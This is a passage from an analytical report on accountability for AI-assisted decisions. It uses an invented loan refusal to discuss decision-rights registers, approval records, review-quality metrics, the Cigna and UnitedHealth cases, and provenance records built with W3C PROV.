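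Adding a third officer can let more wrong recommendations through. If any two of three independent officers can approve, 21.6% of wrong recommendations pass, more than twice as many as when there are two officers and both must agree. If all three must agree, only 2.7% pass, but more correct recommendations are blocked.

### Whom to hold responsible

Each additional approver also adds to the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980 in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that the usual answers, based on hierarchical and collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person did and whether they could have done otherwise.

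*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) applied this approach to large organisations. On the standard view, people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Both officers had to refuse the loan for it to be rejected, so both decisions were causes. If either officer could have rejected it alone, each could have said that the other would have refused anyway. Thompson rejects that excuse because if everyone used it, nobody would be responsible.

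The agency's officer may have a better excuse if nobody told her about the correction. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it was deliberate or negligent, but an official who did not foresee the exact mistake can still be to blame if mistakes of that kind were probable. Credit data change, so somebody should have expected a score to go out of date between approvals hours apart. An officer who sees one summary at a time is harder to blame for not expecting it.

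Thompson proposes assigning responsibility for the process as well as for the outcome. An organisation names people in advance to monitor the process and to change it or recommend changes. He admits the irony that this adds more hands, though their responsibilities are more precisely defined. For the loan, someone would be responsible for ensuring that officers see current scores, whether or not that person could be blamed for this refusal.

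In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think Thompson and others conclude too quickly that individual responsibility falls short in joint action. They attribute that conclusion mainly to a problem of method. An investigator needs much the same facts on either view: who did what, what they knew, and what else they could have done.

### A register of decision rights

A *register of decision rights* lists who may make each decision and under what conditions. In *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms* (October 2026), Coney recommends that investment firms record which AI systems can make decisions, who reviews and approves the output, and how the firm documents this. Coney complains that a policy can call for human oversight without specifying who should step in, at what stage, or what they should check.

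Coney writes about single firms, but the bank and the agency would need a shared register that both sign and neither can change alone, with a version number that officers can cite in their approvals. But a register cannot create authority. If a statute gives the agency alone the power to refuse guarantees, an entry giving that power to the bank has no effect, so lawyers should read the register before developers do.

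A sample entry for loans like the trader's might look like this.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Guaranteed loans to sole traders of €100,000 to €500,000 |
| Recommend | The vendor's assistant, which may not grant or refuse a loan or notify the applicant |
| Grant or refuse | A credit officer at the bank and a guarantee officer at the agency, who must agree |
| Time of effect | When the later of the two officers decides |
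| Evidence | The application, the recommendation and a bureau score fetched within the past 15 minutes |
| Override | Each organisation's head of lending or guarantees may replace their own officer's decision until the joint decision takes effect |
| Absence | A deputy whose name is in the register decides. Nobody may decide for both organisations. If no deputy is available, the application waits. |
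| Deadlock | The two heads discuss the case within five working days. If they still disagree, the applicant gets no guaranteed loan and receives both organisations' reasons. |
| Emergency | Either organisation's duty manager may stop the assistant immediately. Restarting it takes both. An emergency never lets one organisation grant or refuse alone. |
| Corrected data | If the score changes before the decision takes effect, earlier approvals lapse and both officers decide again. If a later correction crosses the threshold, the bank reopens the case within two working days. |
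| Owners | One named person at each organisation, who review the entry every six months |

Under this entry, the agency's system would have fetched the score again at 14:30 and received 610. The bank's approval from 10:06:00 would then have lapsed, so it would not have led to the loan being refused. The officers might still have refused the loan for another reason, but not because of a score of 540. This check would have worked even if the bureau had notified nobody.

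The corrected-data rule has drawbacks. The bureau may charge for each query, and an applicant whose score moves by a point every few days could wait a long time. The organisations could cancel approvals only if a change crosses the threshold, but that assumes officers ignore how far a score is from the threshold. The deadlock rule also favours the lenders, because the applicant gets no guaranteed loan if they can't agree. That may be reasonable where public money is at risk, but applicants should know about it.

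### Proving that an officer holds the office

At 14:30 the bank receives a confirmation from someone who claims to be a guarantee officer. An email address at the agency shows at most that the person has an account there. Organisations have long exchanged lists of authorised signatories, but these go out of date when people change jobs.

A digital credential is a signed statement that the recipient's software can check. One example is the *verifiable Legal Entity Identifier* (vLEI), which builds on the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies organisations, mainly in financial markets. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the LEI system, authorises issuers to give vLEI credentials to organisations. Further credentials link named people to roles in those organisations. If the agency used the scheme, the check would run roughly as follows:

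1. The agency's officer signs the confirmation with a private key.
2. The bank's software checks the signature against the officer's role credential.
3. It follows the chain of signatures from that credential to the agency, the issuer and the foundation.
4. It checks that nobody had revoked any of the credentials by 14:30.
5. It looks up the role in the shared register to see whether it covers a loan of €300,000.

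The bank needs the last step because a job title does not establish how much its holder may refuse.

The European Business Wallet, an EU proposal, would let companies and public bodies identify themselves and exchange signed documents. It could also hold an organisation's LEI. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let an organisation assign roles to the people who use its wallet. But under a recital, these authorisations are technical and neither create nor limit a power of attorney or legal mandate. A wallet role would therefore show only what the agency lets its officer do in the wallet, and the bank would need separate evidence of the officer's authority. The draft supports other ways to supply this evidence, including compatibility with the EU's digital power of attorney and electronic checks of mandates to represent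 an organisation.

The wallet is not yet law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the Council adopted its position in June 2026. In September, MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026) reported that the text still had to go to the full Parliament. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reports that EU leaders want a final agreement before the end of 2026 and that national administrative requirements would still apply. In *European business wallets*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, calls for more harmonised mandate structures. For now, rather than wait for the wallet, the bank and the agency would do better to agree on a signed list of officers, with a duty to report departures the same day.

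### One named owner for each AI system

A common proposal is to give every AI system one named, accountable owner. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *WHO GOVERNS THE MACHINE?*, claim that most organisations can't say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. They make this claim while introducing their own governance framework, so it is better read as motivation for the framework than as a measured result. But Coney also finds that partners, investors and regulators ultimately ask whether a named person owned the decision and whether a record shows it.

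The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. Thompson understands the political reasons but argues that an analysis without individual responsibility gives future decision makers inadequate guidance.

The main objection is that the owner may have little power over the system. Suppose the bank names its head of lending technology as the assistant's owner. She can't inspect the underlying model, correct the bureau's data or give orders to the agency's officer. Thompson warns that holding someone in her position responsible either punishes them unfairly or lets them "take responsibility" without consequences.

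*Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes a product manager responsible throughout a system's life and gives senior management overall responsibility. If the system comes from a supplier, the controller still has primary responsibility for ensuring that it can produce explanations. The guidance is under review and would not bind a bank in the EU, but its distinction between an organisation's responsibility and an individual's is useful. The bank can be responsible for buying a system it cannot explain, even if its head of lending technology had no say in the purchase.

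On balance, the proposal is worth adopting, provided the owner's powers match the job. The owner of the bank's assistant would need the power to stop it without asking anyone, reject a new model version and obtain the vendor's logs. Thompson adds that overseers should be independent and knowledgeable, but that these aims conflict because people often learn how an organisation really works from colleagues they depend on.

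No single owner could cover all five organisations, because nobody has authority over all of them. A workable arrangement would have one owner in each organisation, plus one person authorised by both the bank and the agency to halt their joint decisions. The bank can test whether its own owner is able to stop the assistant by asking her to switch it off for an hour one evening. If she has to ask the vendor first, the bank should change the contract before it puts her name in the register.

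## Recording an approval so that it shows whether anyone reviewed

A register of decision rights can show that the bank's officer was entitled to accept the assistant's recommendation at 10:06:00, but not whether he read anything first. The bank will need to know this if it argues that he, and not the software, made the decision.

### What a signature has to contain

US rules on medicines offer a useful minimum for what an approval record should contain. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will treat electronic records and signatures from drug makers and other regulated companies as equivalent to paper ones. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997) requires a signed record to contain the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility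 or authorship.

A plain "accept" button doesn't record what an officer means by clicking it. He might mean that he checked the application and agrees, that he trusts someone else's check, or only that the file can move to the next stage.

Part 11 also requires companies to link each signature to its record so that nobody can easily copy it to another record. Their systems must check that each signer has the authority to sign, and changes to a record must not hide earlier entries. Companies also need written policies that hold people responsible for what they sign.

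None of this proves that a review took place. A signer who stays logged in needs two identifiers, such as a user code and a password, for the first signature but only one for each signature after that. Someone could therefore sign hundreds of records in one sitting, each with a name, a time and the word "review". The rules on signatures set no minimum reading time and don't require the signer to open any document. The word "review" next to a name is the signer's claim to have reviewed the record, and it is useful mainly because the signer can be held responsible if the claim is false.

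### What to record about the review

Part 11 doesn't apply to the bank or the agency, but they could adopt its three items and add what an AI-assisted decision needs.

| What to record | What an investigator could learn about 10:06:00 |
|---|---|
| Name, role and the register entry relied on | Whether the officer could refuse a loan of €300,000 |
| Meaning of the approval, chosen from a short list | Whether he claimed to have reviewed the application |
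| A copy of what was on screen, with the age of each figure | Whether he saw the 540, and how old it was |
| When he opened the application and when the recommendation appeared | Whether the 50 seconds followed a longer reading |
| Documents opened | Whether he looked at the bank statements |
| Changes, with the old and new versions | Whether he corrected or added anything |
| Reason, in his own words | Whether he had grounds beyond the score |
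| Number of applications approved by the same click | Whether this was one of a batch |
| Targets in force that day | Whether the bank had told staff how fast to work or how often to agree |
| "No person reviewed", with the rule that applied | Whether anyone looked at all |

The software should fill in most of these items itself, since an officer who skipped the evidence is unlikely to say so. If the officer opened nothing, the software should record "no evidence opened" rather than leave a blank, which could also mean that the logging had failed.

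Only the officer can supply the reason, but he can easily paste it from the recommendation. "540 is below 600" repeats what the assistant gave him, while "Turnover has fallen by a third since March" suggests that he looked at the statements, at least if the assistant hadn't mentioned turnover. The bank could require officers to include in each reason one fact from the evidence that was not in the recommendation, though some would soon learn where to find one without reviewing the rest.

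Opening a document is also weak evidence of reading it. More detailed tracking, such as recording scrolling or eye movements, would add a little evidence, but it would mean monitoring staff much more closely, and that monitoring needs its own limits.

### Batch signatures at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments that it accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for refusal and sent it to one of the company's doctors to sign. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

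A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 claims took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim is an average over batches, so it's possible that nobody spent that long on any one claim. If an audit trail doesn't record which approvals were submitted together, it might show 50 separate approvals, each apparently by a doctor who had considered one patient.

One patient, himself a physician, received a letter signed by a Cigna doctor refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary". According to the spreadsheet ProPublica saw, the same doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at the reported average time per claim. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Alan Muney,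 who led the team that created PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these refusals. It makes sense to require a record of whether a person reviewed each claim, because an entry of "no person reviewed" would have been hard to reconcile with the signed letter.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said PxDx speeds up payment and cannot deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment. In its answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

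In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say that doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of insurance claims en masse without meaningful medical review. In March 2025 the court dismissed all legal claims by three of the six named plaintiffs, along with one of the federal claims that all six had made. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted that those three lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients may be unable to tell from a letter which process led to a refusal. If the record of each insurance claim named the process, they could find out before they sued.

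The California court has not ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate, and the case is still at an early stage although it was filed in 2023. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members. Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

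### Targets for staff at UnitedHealth

A reviewer can also look at a case properly and still not be free to disagree. The insurer UnitedHealth allegedly put medical staff in this position. Its subsidiary naviHealth has a tool, nH Predict, that compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressured medical staff to cut off payments in line with the algorithm, according to the extract in KFF Health News' *Care Denials by UnitedHealth Were Driven by Algorithms, Staff Allege*.

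According to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed this to 1%. Managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. STAT's own summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target, so a manager could presumably offset a longer stay with a shorter one, but she would still have very little room for judgement. If she had ten patients with projected stays of 20 days each, 1% of the total would be two days, so she could give one patient two more days only if the other nine kept to their projections.

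Kelly, in *News Briefs*, quotes UnitedHealth's reply that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage determinations. That could be literally true even if the targets existed, because a person might make every determination and still have a strong reason to arrive at the tool's number. Targets therefore belong in the approval record. Without them, an investigator who found that staff almost never departed from the estimate might conclude that the estimate was very good.

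The allegation about the 1% target also appears in the *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al Complaint* (2023), which two families' lawyers filed in Minnesota. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, covers the case since then. In February 2025 a judge let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. Georgetown Law lists that order under 9 March. By October 2026 the court had not certified a class or decided whether the allegations were true.

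The newsletter also repeats the complaint's best-known figure, that patients won about 90% of appeals against these denials. But only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals for every 10,000 denials, with the other 9,980 untested. The 90% figure is still a bad sign, but it is a poor estimate of how many denials were wrong overall, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

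### How people check AI advice

Experiments suggest that reviewers often accept wrong advice even when nobody has set them a target. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got correct suggestions throughout, while the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Part of that gap may reflect how much correct advice helped the first group, rather than how much the errors harmed the second. Even so, the training didn't make the doctors immune to bad suggestions.

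In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it. Requiring some participants to correct the errors they flagged reduced their engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The same could happen at the bank if an officer can accept with one click but must write a paragraph to override, which is a common design. It would be better to require a reason of similar length for either choice.

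*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) tested how simulated AI recommendations affected 528 people's choices between job candidates. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of different racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. An auditor who read one of these decisions would probably have found nothing wrong, because the chosen candidate was qualified and the bias appeared only across many decisions.

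All three studies used artificial tasks, and a loan officer who knows the local businesses may do better. But the results are consistent with Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Green argued that requiring it anyway legitimises faulty systems and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

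Green's argument applies to approval records too. A bank with a complete file for every approval click may find it easier to defend a review process that catches almost nothing. The main reply is that someone would need those same files, collected over many applications, to discover that the process catches so little.

### Approval fatigue

Frequent requests for approval make careful review less likely. NIST's *Back to the Future*, which the Japanese technology site @IT dates to 27 August 2026, calls this "consent fatigue". The post concerns AI agents that take actions such as querying databases and ask users for access to new data or tools. Users who get too many of these requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, which undermines the accountability that their approval was supposed to provide. The post compares this to attackers sending someone login prompts until the person approves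 one to make the prompts stop.

The post has no figures on how often this happens. It briefly mentions that AI companies are working on an alternative called "flight plans", which are sets of actions that a person approves in advance. The idea seems promising for routine steps. If an officer at the trader's bank had to approve six steps for each of 40 applications a day, he would get 240 requests. With an approved plan, the assistant could fetch a credit score or read the agreed accounts without a new approval, and he would get a request only if it attempted something else. He would then have more time for the decision on the loan, which the plan should not cover.

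The bank would have to record who approved the plan, which version applied and when it expired. For each step within the plan, the entry should be "permitted by plan, no person reviewed". As with any approval by rule, one mistake in the plan could affect every application, but approving the plan is probably still safer than having people click "approve" 240 times without seriously reviewing anything.

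### Review time

The bank could use its records to estimate how well officers review in general. The easiest indicator is how long an officer takes to approve a recommendation after it appears.

A very short approval time can rule out a review, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A long one is much weaker evidence that a review took place, because the officer may have been on the phone. Experienced officers can also be fast for good reasons, especially with applications that obviously pass or fail. Approval times are therefore most useful when compared with the amount of evidence. Two minutes is plenty for a one-page application but implausibly short for 40 pages of accounts.

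If the bank set a minimum of 60 seconds, some officers would open the next application, do something else and approve it at 61 seconds. A cluster of approvals just above the minimum would reveal this, but only until officers learned to vary the delay. Cigna's reported monthly scorecards gave medical directors the opposite incentive, to work faster, by showing them how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. If managers use the same figure to reward speed and to demonstrate care, reviewers will probably prioritise speed.

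### Override rate

Another indicator of review is the override rate, which is how often an officer rejects the assistant's recommendation. An officer who accepts all of 5,000 recommendations appears to be approving them without review, unless the assistant is nearly always right. The officers in the following invented example have the same override rate.

| Officer | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Override rate | Errors caught |
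|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good assistant | 20 | 18 | 0 | 1.8% | 90% |
| Inattentive, with a poor assistant | 100 | 18 | 0 | 1.8% | 18% |
| Overrides 18 at random, with a poor assistant | 100 | about 2 | about 16 | 1.8% | about 2% |

To tell them apart, the bank would have to know which recommendations were wrong, and for loans it often can't. It will learn whether borrowers repay the loans it grants, but not whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A wrongful refusal like the trader's may not show up in the bank's figures unless the applicant complains.

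Targets distort this indicator in either direction. A limit on departures from the algorithm, like the one naviHealth allegedly imposed, reduces overrides. A required minimum encourages officers to override at random, or to change small details so that they can count the changes as overrides. The bank is better off watching for sudden changes than aiming for a particular rate. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% in the month after a new performance target, someone should ask officers why.

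### Planted errors

The bank could instead insert applications with recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the officers catch. Qazi and colleagues used this method in their experiment. It directly measures the share of errors each officer misses, which the earlier calculation about second approvers assumed to be 30%.

Measuring an officer's detection rate takes a long time. If one application in 100 is a test, an officer who handles 40 a day will see 20 tests in ten working weeks. If he catches 14, his detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so he could be poor or very good. After about a year he will have seen 100 tests, and if he catches 70, the interval is still 60% to 79%. Results for a whole team are more useful and less likely to be used to punish individuals for bad luck.

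More frequent tests would give an answer sooner, but they change the behaviour being measured. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for target objects in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Reviewing loan applications is a different task, but an officer who expects one file in five to be a test will probably be unusually alert. The bank would then overestimate how well he normally works.

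Whoever designs the tests can also make them too easy, for example by planting a score of 54 instead of 540. Officers may recognise fake applicants and warn each other. An officer who overrides everything will catch every planted error, so the bank also has to count how often he rejects correct recommendations. To stop anyone from dropping embarrassing results, the test designer could give an auditor a sealed list of the planted cases before the test begins.

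At the trader's bank, a fake application in the live system could also trigger a real query at the credit bureau and a real guarantee decision at the agency. The bank would need both organisations to agree to the test. Alternatively, it could use copies of closed applications in a separate system, but officers would be more likely to realise that it was a test.

Despite these problems, planted errors are the best of the three indicators, because the bank knows the right answer. Review times and override rates are easier to collect and can help the bank decide where to test.

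### The officer's 50 seconds

An investigator who had only the times of the recommendation and the approval could establish that the bank's officer had at most 50 seconds to consider the recommendation. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, he could have read about 200 words in that time, which is enough for a short recommendation but not for several months of bank statements as well. He might, however, have read the application before the assistant finished. The approval record in the earlier table would distinguish between these possibilities, as two invented versions show.

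| Item | A version that suggests review | A version that suggests a click |
|---|---|---|
| Application first opened | 09:51 | Never |
| Documents opened | Application, bank statements | None |
| Recommendation appeared | 10:05:10 | 10:05:10 |
| Approval | 10:06:00 | 10:06:00 |
| Reason | "Low score, and turnover has fallen since March" | "As recommended" |
| Applications approved by the same click | 1 | 12 |

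In the left-hand version, the 50 seconds came at the end of a 15-minute review. In the right-hand version, they could have been spent on anything, so the trader would have a much stronger argument that the credit score or the assistant had effectively made the decision.

The override rate can't show which version is closer to the truth, since one acceptance is compatible with any rate. If the officer had accepted all of the last 900 recommendations he received, the investigator would have reason to look more closely at the assistant's accuracy and the officer's working conditions. A detection rate from planted errors would give the investigator some idea of how often he catches mistakes, but it wouldn't show whether he was paying attention that morning.

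A careful review at 10:06 might not have helped the trader either, because the bureau had not yet corrected the score of 540. The officer might have queried the score because the statements looked too healthy for it, but he could also have done his job well and still approved the refusal. The agency's officer had a better chance of catching the error. If her screen at 14:30 had shown "540, supplied at 10:02", she would have known that the score was nearly four and a half hours old. A copy of that screen would show an investigator whether she had the information she needed to ask for a new score.

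## Recording the data and the model behind a recommendation

An approval record can show that the bank's officer read the recommendation before accepting it, but not how the assistant arrived at it. When the trader objects eight months later, the bureau will have corrected the score, the vendor may have rewritten the assistant's instructions, and the model company may have withdrawn the model. The bank can explain the recommendation only if somebody recorded the score, instructions and model as they stood at 10:05:10.

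### What to record with each recommendation

*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) starts from the explanations an organisation will have to give, because the record of a decision must contain enough detail to support all of them. The bank should at least be able to explain which data counted against the trader and whether different data would have changed the recommendation. To do so, it needs to record most of the items below.

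| Item | For the trader's loan | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data and their version | The score of 540, its version number and the time the bureau supplied it; the account data the assistant read | Bureau and bank |
| Retrieved documents | The pages of lending policy the assistant looked up, and their edition | Bank or vendor |
| Prompt | The complete text that went to the model, including standing instructions | Vendor |
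| Model version | The exact release, since a product name can cover several | Model company |
| Settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), length limit, available tools | Vendor |
| Thresholds | 600, who set it and when | Bank |
| Later processing | Filters, and any code that turned the model's text into a recommendation | Vendor |
| Output as shown | The text and layout on the officer's screen | Bank |

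It is easy to forget the processing that happens after the model produces its output. For example, the model's output might have been "Score below threshold, consider asking for recent accounts", which the vendor's software displayed as "Refuse". An investigator who saw only the screen would blame the model, and one who saw only the model's output might think the officer had ignored it.

Ojewale and colleagues aim to preserve enough settings to identify when a change in configuration could explain a change in results, but not every low-level setting. That is sensible for following a system over several years, but a dispute over a single loan needs a more detailed record. For example, a template identifier might let a reviewer retrieve the words "The applicant's credit score is ___" but not the disputed score that filled the blank.

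The ICO's *Documentation* recommends recording whether data are up to date and how staff will see the model's result, including any measures of uncertainty. Most of its list concerns the system's design, so the bank could follow it and still have no copy of what its officer saw that morning. The software should save the items in the table as it sends the request and receives the answer. If someone assembles them later from the current settings, the record may not describe the assistant the officer used.

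### The loan as a PROV graph

A list of inputs doesn't show how they are connected. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has published PROV, a general model for describing where things came from. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines its three basic types. An *entity* is a physical, digital or other thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document. An *activity* occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Agents include people and organisations, so the bank's officer counts as one, not only the assistant.

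Because an entity has fixed aspects, the scores of 540 and 610 are separate entities, and the second is a revision of the first. Part of the graph for the trader's loan would look like this. Each line reads from left to right, and most go from something later to something earlier.

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Score, version 1 (540) | was generated by | The bureau's calculation |
| Preparing the recommendation | used | Score, version 1; account data; prompt |
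| Preparing the recommendation | was associated with | The assistant |
| Recommendation | was generated by | Preparing the recommendation, 10:05:10 |
| The bank's approval, 10:06:00 | used | Recommendation |
| The bank's officer | acted on behalf of | The bank |
| Score, version 2 (610) | was a revision of | Score, version 1 |
| Score, version 1 | was invalidated by | The bureau's correction, 13:10 |
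| Summary for the agency | was derived from | Score, version 1 |
| The agency's confirmation, 14:30 | used | Summary for the agency |

The bureau can mark version 1 as invalid and still keep it, because invalidating an entity doesn't have to mean deleting it. In one of W3C's examples, a two-for-one beer offer expires when happy hour ends, although the voucher still exists.

Under PROV's rules, no activity can start using an entity after the entity has been invalidated. If the agency's officer had used the score of 540 directly at 14:30, software could have detected the conflict with the bureau's correction. But she used a summary, which is a separate entity that nobody had invalidated, so the graph breaks no rule. The bank and the agency would need to add their own rule to flag any decision based on something derived from an invalidated score.

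Two people can make conflicting statements about the same thing and both are valid PROV, according to the documentation for prov, a Python implementation of the model. If the bureau records that it notified the bank at 13:11 and the bank records that it received no notice, one graph can contain both claims, and PROV doesn't establish which is true.

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended the model to AI agents. Their software records each call to a language model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. It also saves the provider, the model's name and settings such as temperature. They tried it on a metal 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which a language model chooses how to print each layer. Each choice depends partly on earlier ones, so one mistake can affect every later layer. Users can follow the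 graph back from a bad output to its source, or forward from a bad input to everything it affected.

The bank needs the forward search when a score changes. But the evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still being developed. The design also relies on a central service that collects all records in one database, and the five organisations in the loan case have no such service.

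### Keeping a copy, a hash or a reference

The bank can keep the score itself, a reference to the bureau's record and a hash of that record, or the reference alone. An investigator can find the score of 540 with any of the three unless the bureau changes its record, in which case they give different results.

| What the bank kept | After the bureau corrects the score to 610 | After the bureau deletes the record |
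|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The bank still has the 540 | The bank still has the 540 but can't check it against the original |
| Reference and hash | The hash doesn't match the new record, which proves a change. If the bureau kept version 1, the hash confirms it. | The hash can confirm a copy that someone else produces, but can't restore the score |
| Reference alone | The reference leads to 610, unless it names a version that the bureau kept | An investigator learns only that the bank referred to some record |

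Recording only a reference to the data can be worse than keeping no evidence, because the data may change after the decision. An investigator who followed the reference eight months later would see a score of 610 next to a refusal, and might wrongly conclude that the assistant had ignored the threshold.

A copy in the bank's own files shows only what the bank claims to have received. If the bureau digitally signs its reply, the bank can prove that the score of 540 came from the bureau, since the bank can't produce that signature itself. The signature doesn't prove that the score was correct, and in this case the score was wrong.

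The software should hash the bureau's whole reply together with a long random number, and protect that number as carefully as the score. If it hashed only a score between 0 and 1,000, a computer could hash all 1,001 possible values almost instantly and find the match. An investigator could recover a deleted score this way, but so could anyone else who obtained the hash. The software also has to protect the hash from later changes, for instance by storing it in a tamper-evident log.

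A signed copy is the best choice for the score, because the score is tiny and the whole dispute depends on it. Bank statements are harder, because complete copies would duplicate a lot of personal data that the bank would have to secure and eventually erase. The bank could instead copy the figures used in the prompt and keep a reference and hash for the rest, provided that whoever holds the statements agrees to keep that version for as long as the applicant can complain.

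The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues logs hashes of a model's requests and responses, with at most a short preview of the text. This protects customers' privacy, but the bank could use the log to explain a recommendation only if someone had kept the full text elsewhere.

### Getting the correction to the agency

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) contains an example much like the trader's. A newspaper publishes a chart based on government data that leave out one postal area. A blogger traces the error to the data and contacts the government agency. The agency issues a revised dataset, and the chart's maker draws a new chart about a month after the first. The graph records all of this, but nobody notifies the chart's maker, who happens to notice the new data. PROV can help identify who needs to know about a correction, but it doesn't notify them.

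The following invented sequence would have used three of the 80 minutes between the bureau's correction and the agency's confirmation.

1. At 13:10 the bureau saves 610 as version 2, marks version 1 as invalid and notifies everyone who received version 1, including the bank. The notice identifies both versions and gives the reason for the change.
2. At 13:11 the bank's software searches forward from version 1. It finds the recommendation, the officer's approval and the summary for the agency.
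3. At 13:12 the bank forwards the notice to the agency with the application number.
4. At 13:13 the agency's software acknowledges the notice and blocks any confirmation until the officer has opened the new score.

If no acknowledgement arrived by 13:30, the bank's software could prompt a member of staff to phone the agency. Each organisation should record when it sent or received the notice, and the agency should also record when its officer opened it. Otherwise the investigator will know that the bureau sent the notice but not where it stopped.

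This sequence is most likely to fail at the bank. The bureau may not know that the agency is involved and may have no legal duty to notify it. The agency could subscribe to the bureau's corrections directly, but the bureau would need a legal basis for sending them.

The 15-minute limit in the sample register entry works without notices, but it doesn't help with a correction made at 15:00, after the refusal has taken effect. The organisations need notices for corrections made after a decision takes effect, and a fresh score to account for earlier ones.

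### Whether the score influenced the recommendation

If the bank's file lists the 540 under "data used", a reader could understand this in at least three ways:

- The score was *available*, so the assistant could have looked it up.
- The score was *in the input*, so the text that went to the model contained it.
- The score *influenced* the output, so the recommendation would probably have been different with another score.

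Permission records can show that data were available to the assistant, and a saved prompt can show which data it read, but neither shows whether the data affected the recommendation. For example, the trader's account data were available from 09:58, but the assistant might have read only the current balance, and that balance might not have affected the model's recommendation.

In PROV, one entity derives from another only if the other influenced it, and users have to work out how to establish that influence. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. The graph above therefore records only that preparing the recommendation "used" the score of 540. The summary did derive from the score, because the score was displayed in it.

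In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish influence from support. For example, a false item in an AI agent's memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it. They call a link between a source and a conclusion a "candidate" when records show that content could have flowed from one to the other but don't establish that the source supports the conclusion. The bank's file would benefit from the same distinction between possible influence and established support.

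A survey of 71 works found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the complete chain of provenance. The survey followed citations from 15 starting points and had no second independent coder, so it may have missed such a benchmark. Ojewale and colleagues also accept that an audit trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another.

### Asking the model for its reasons

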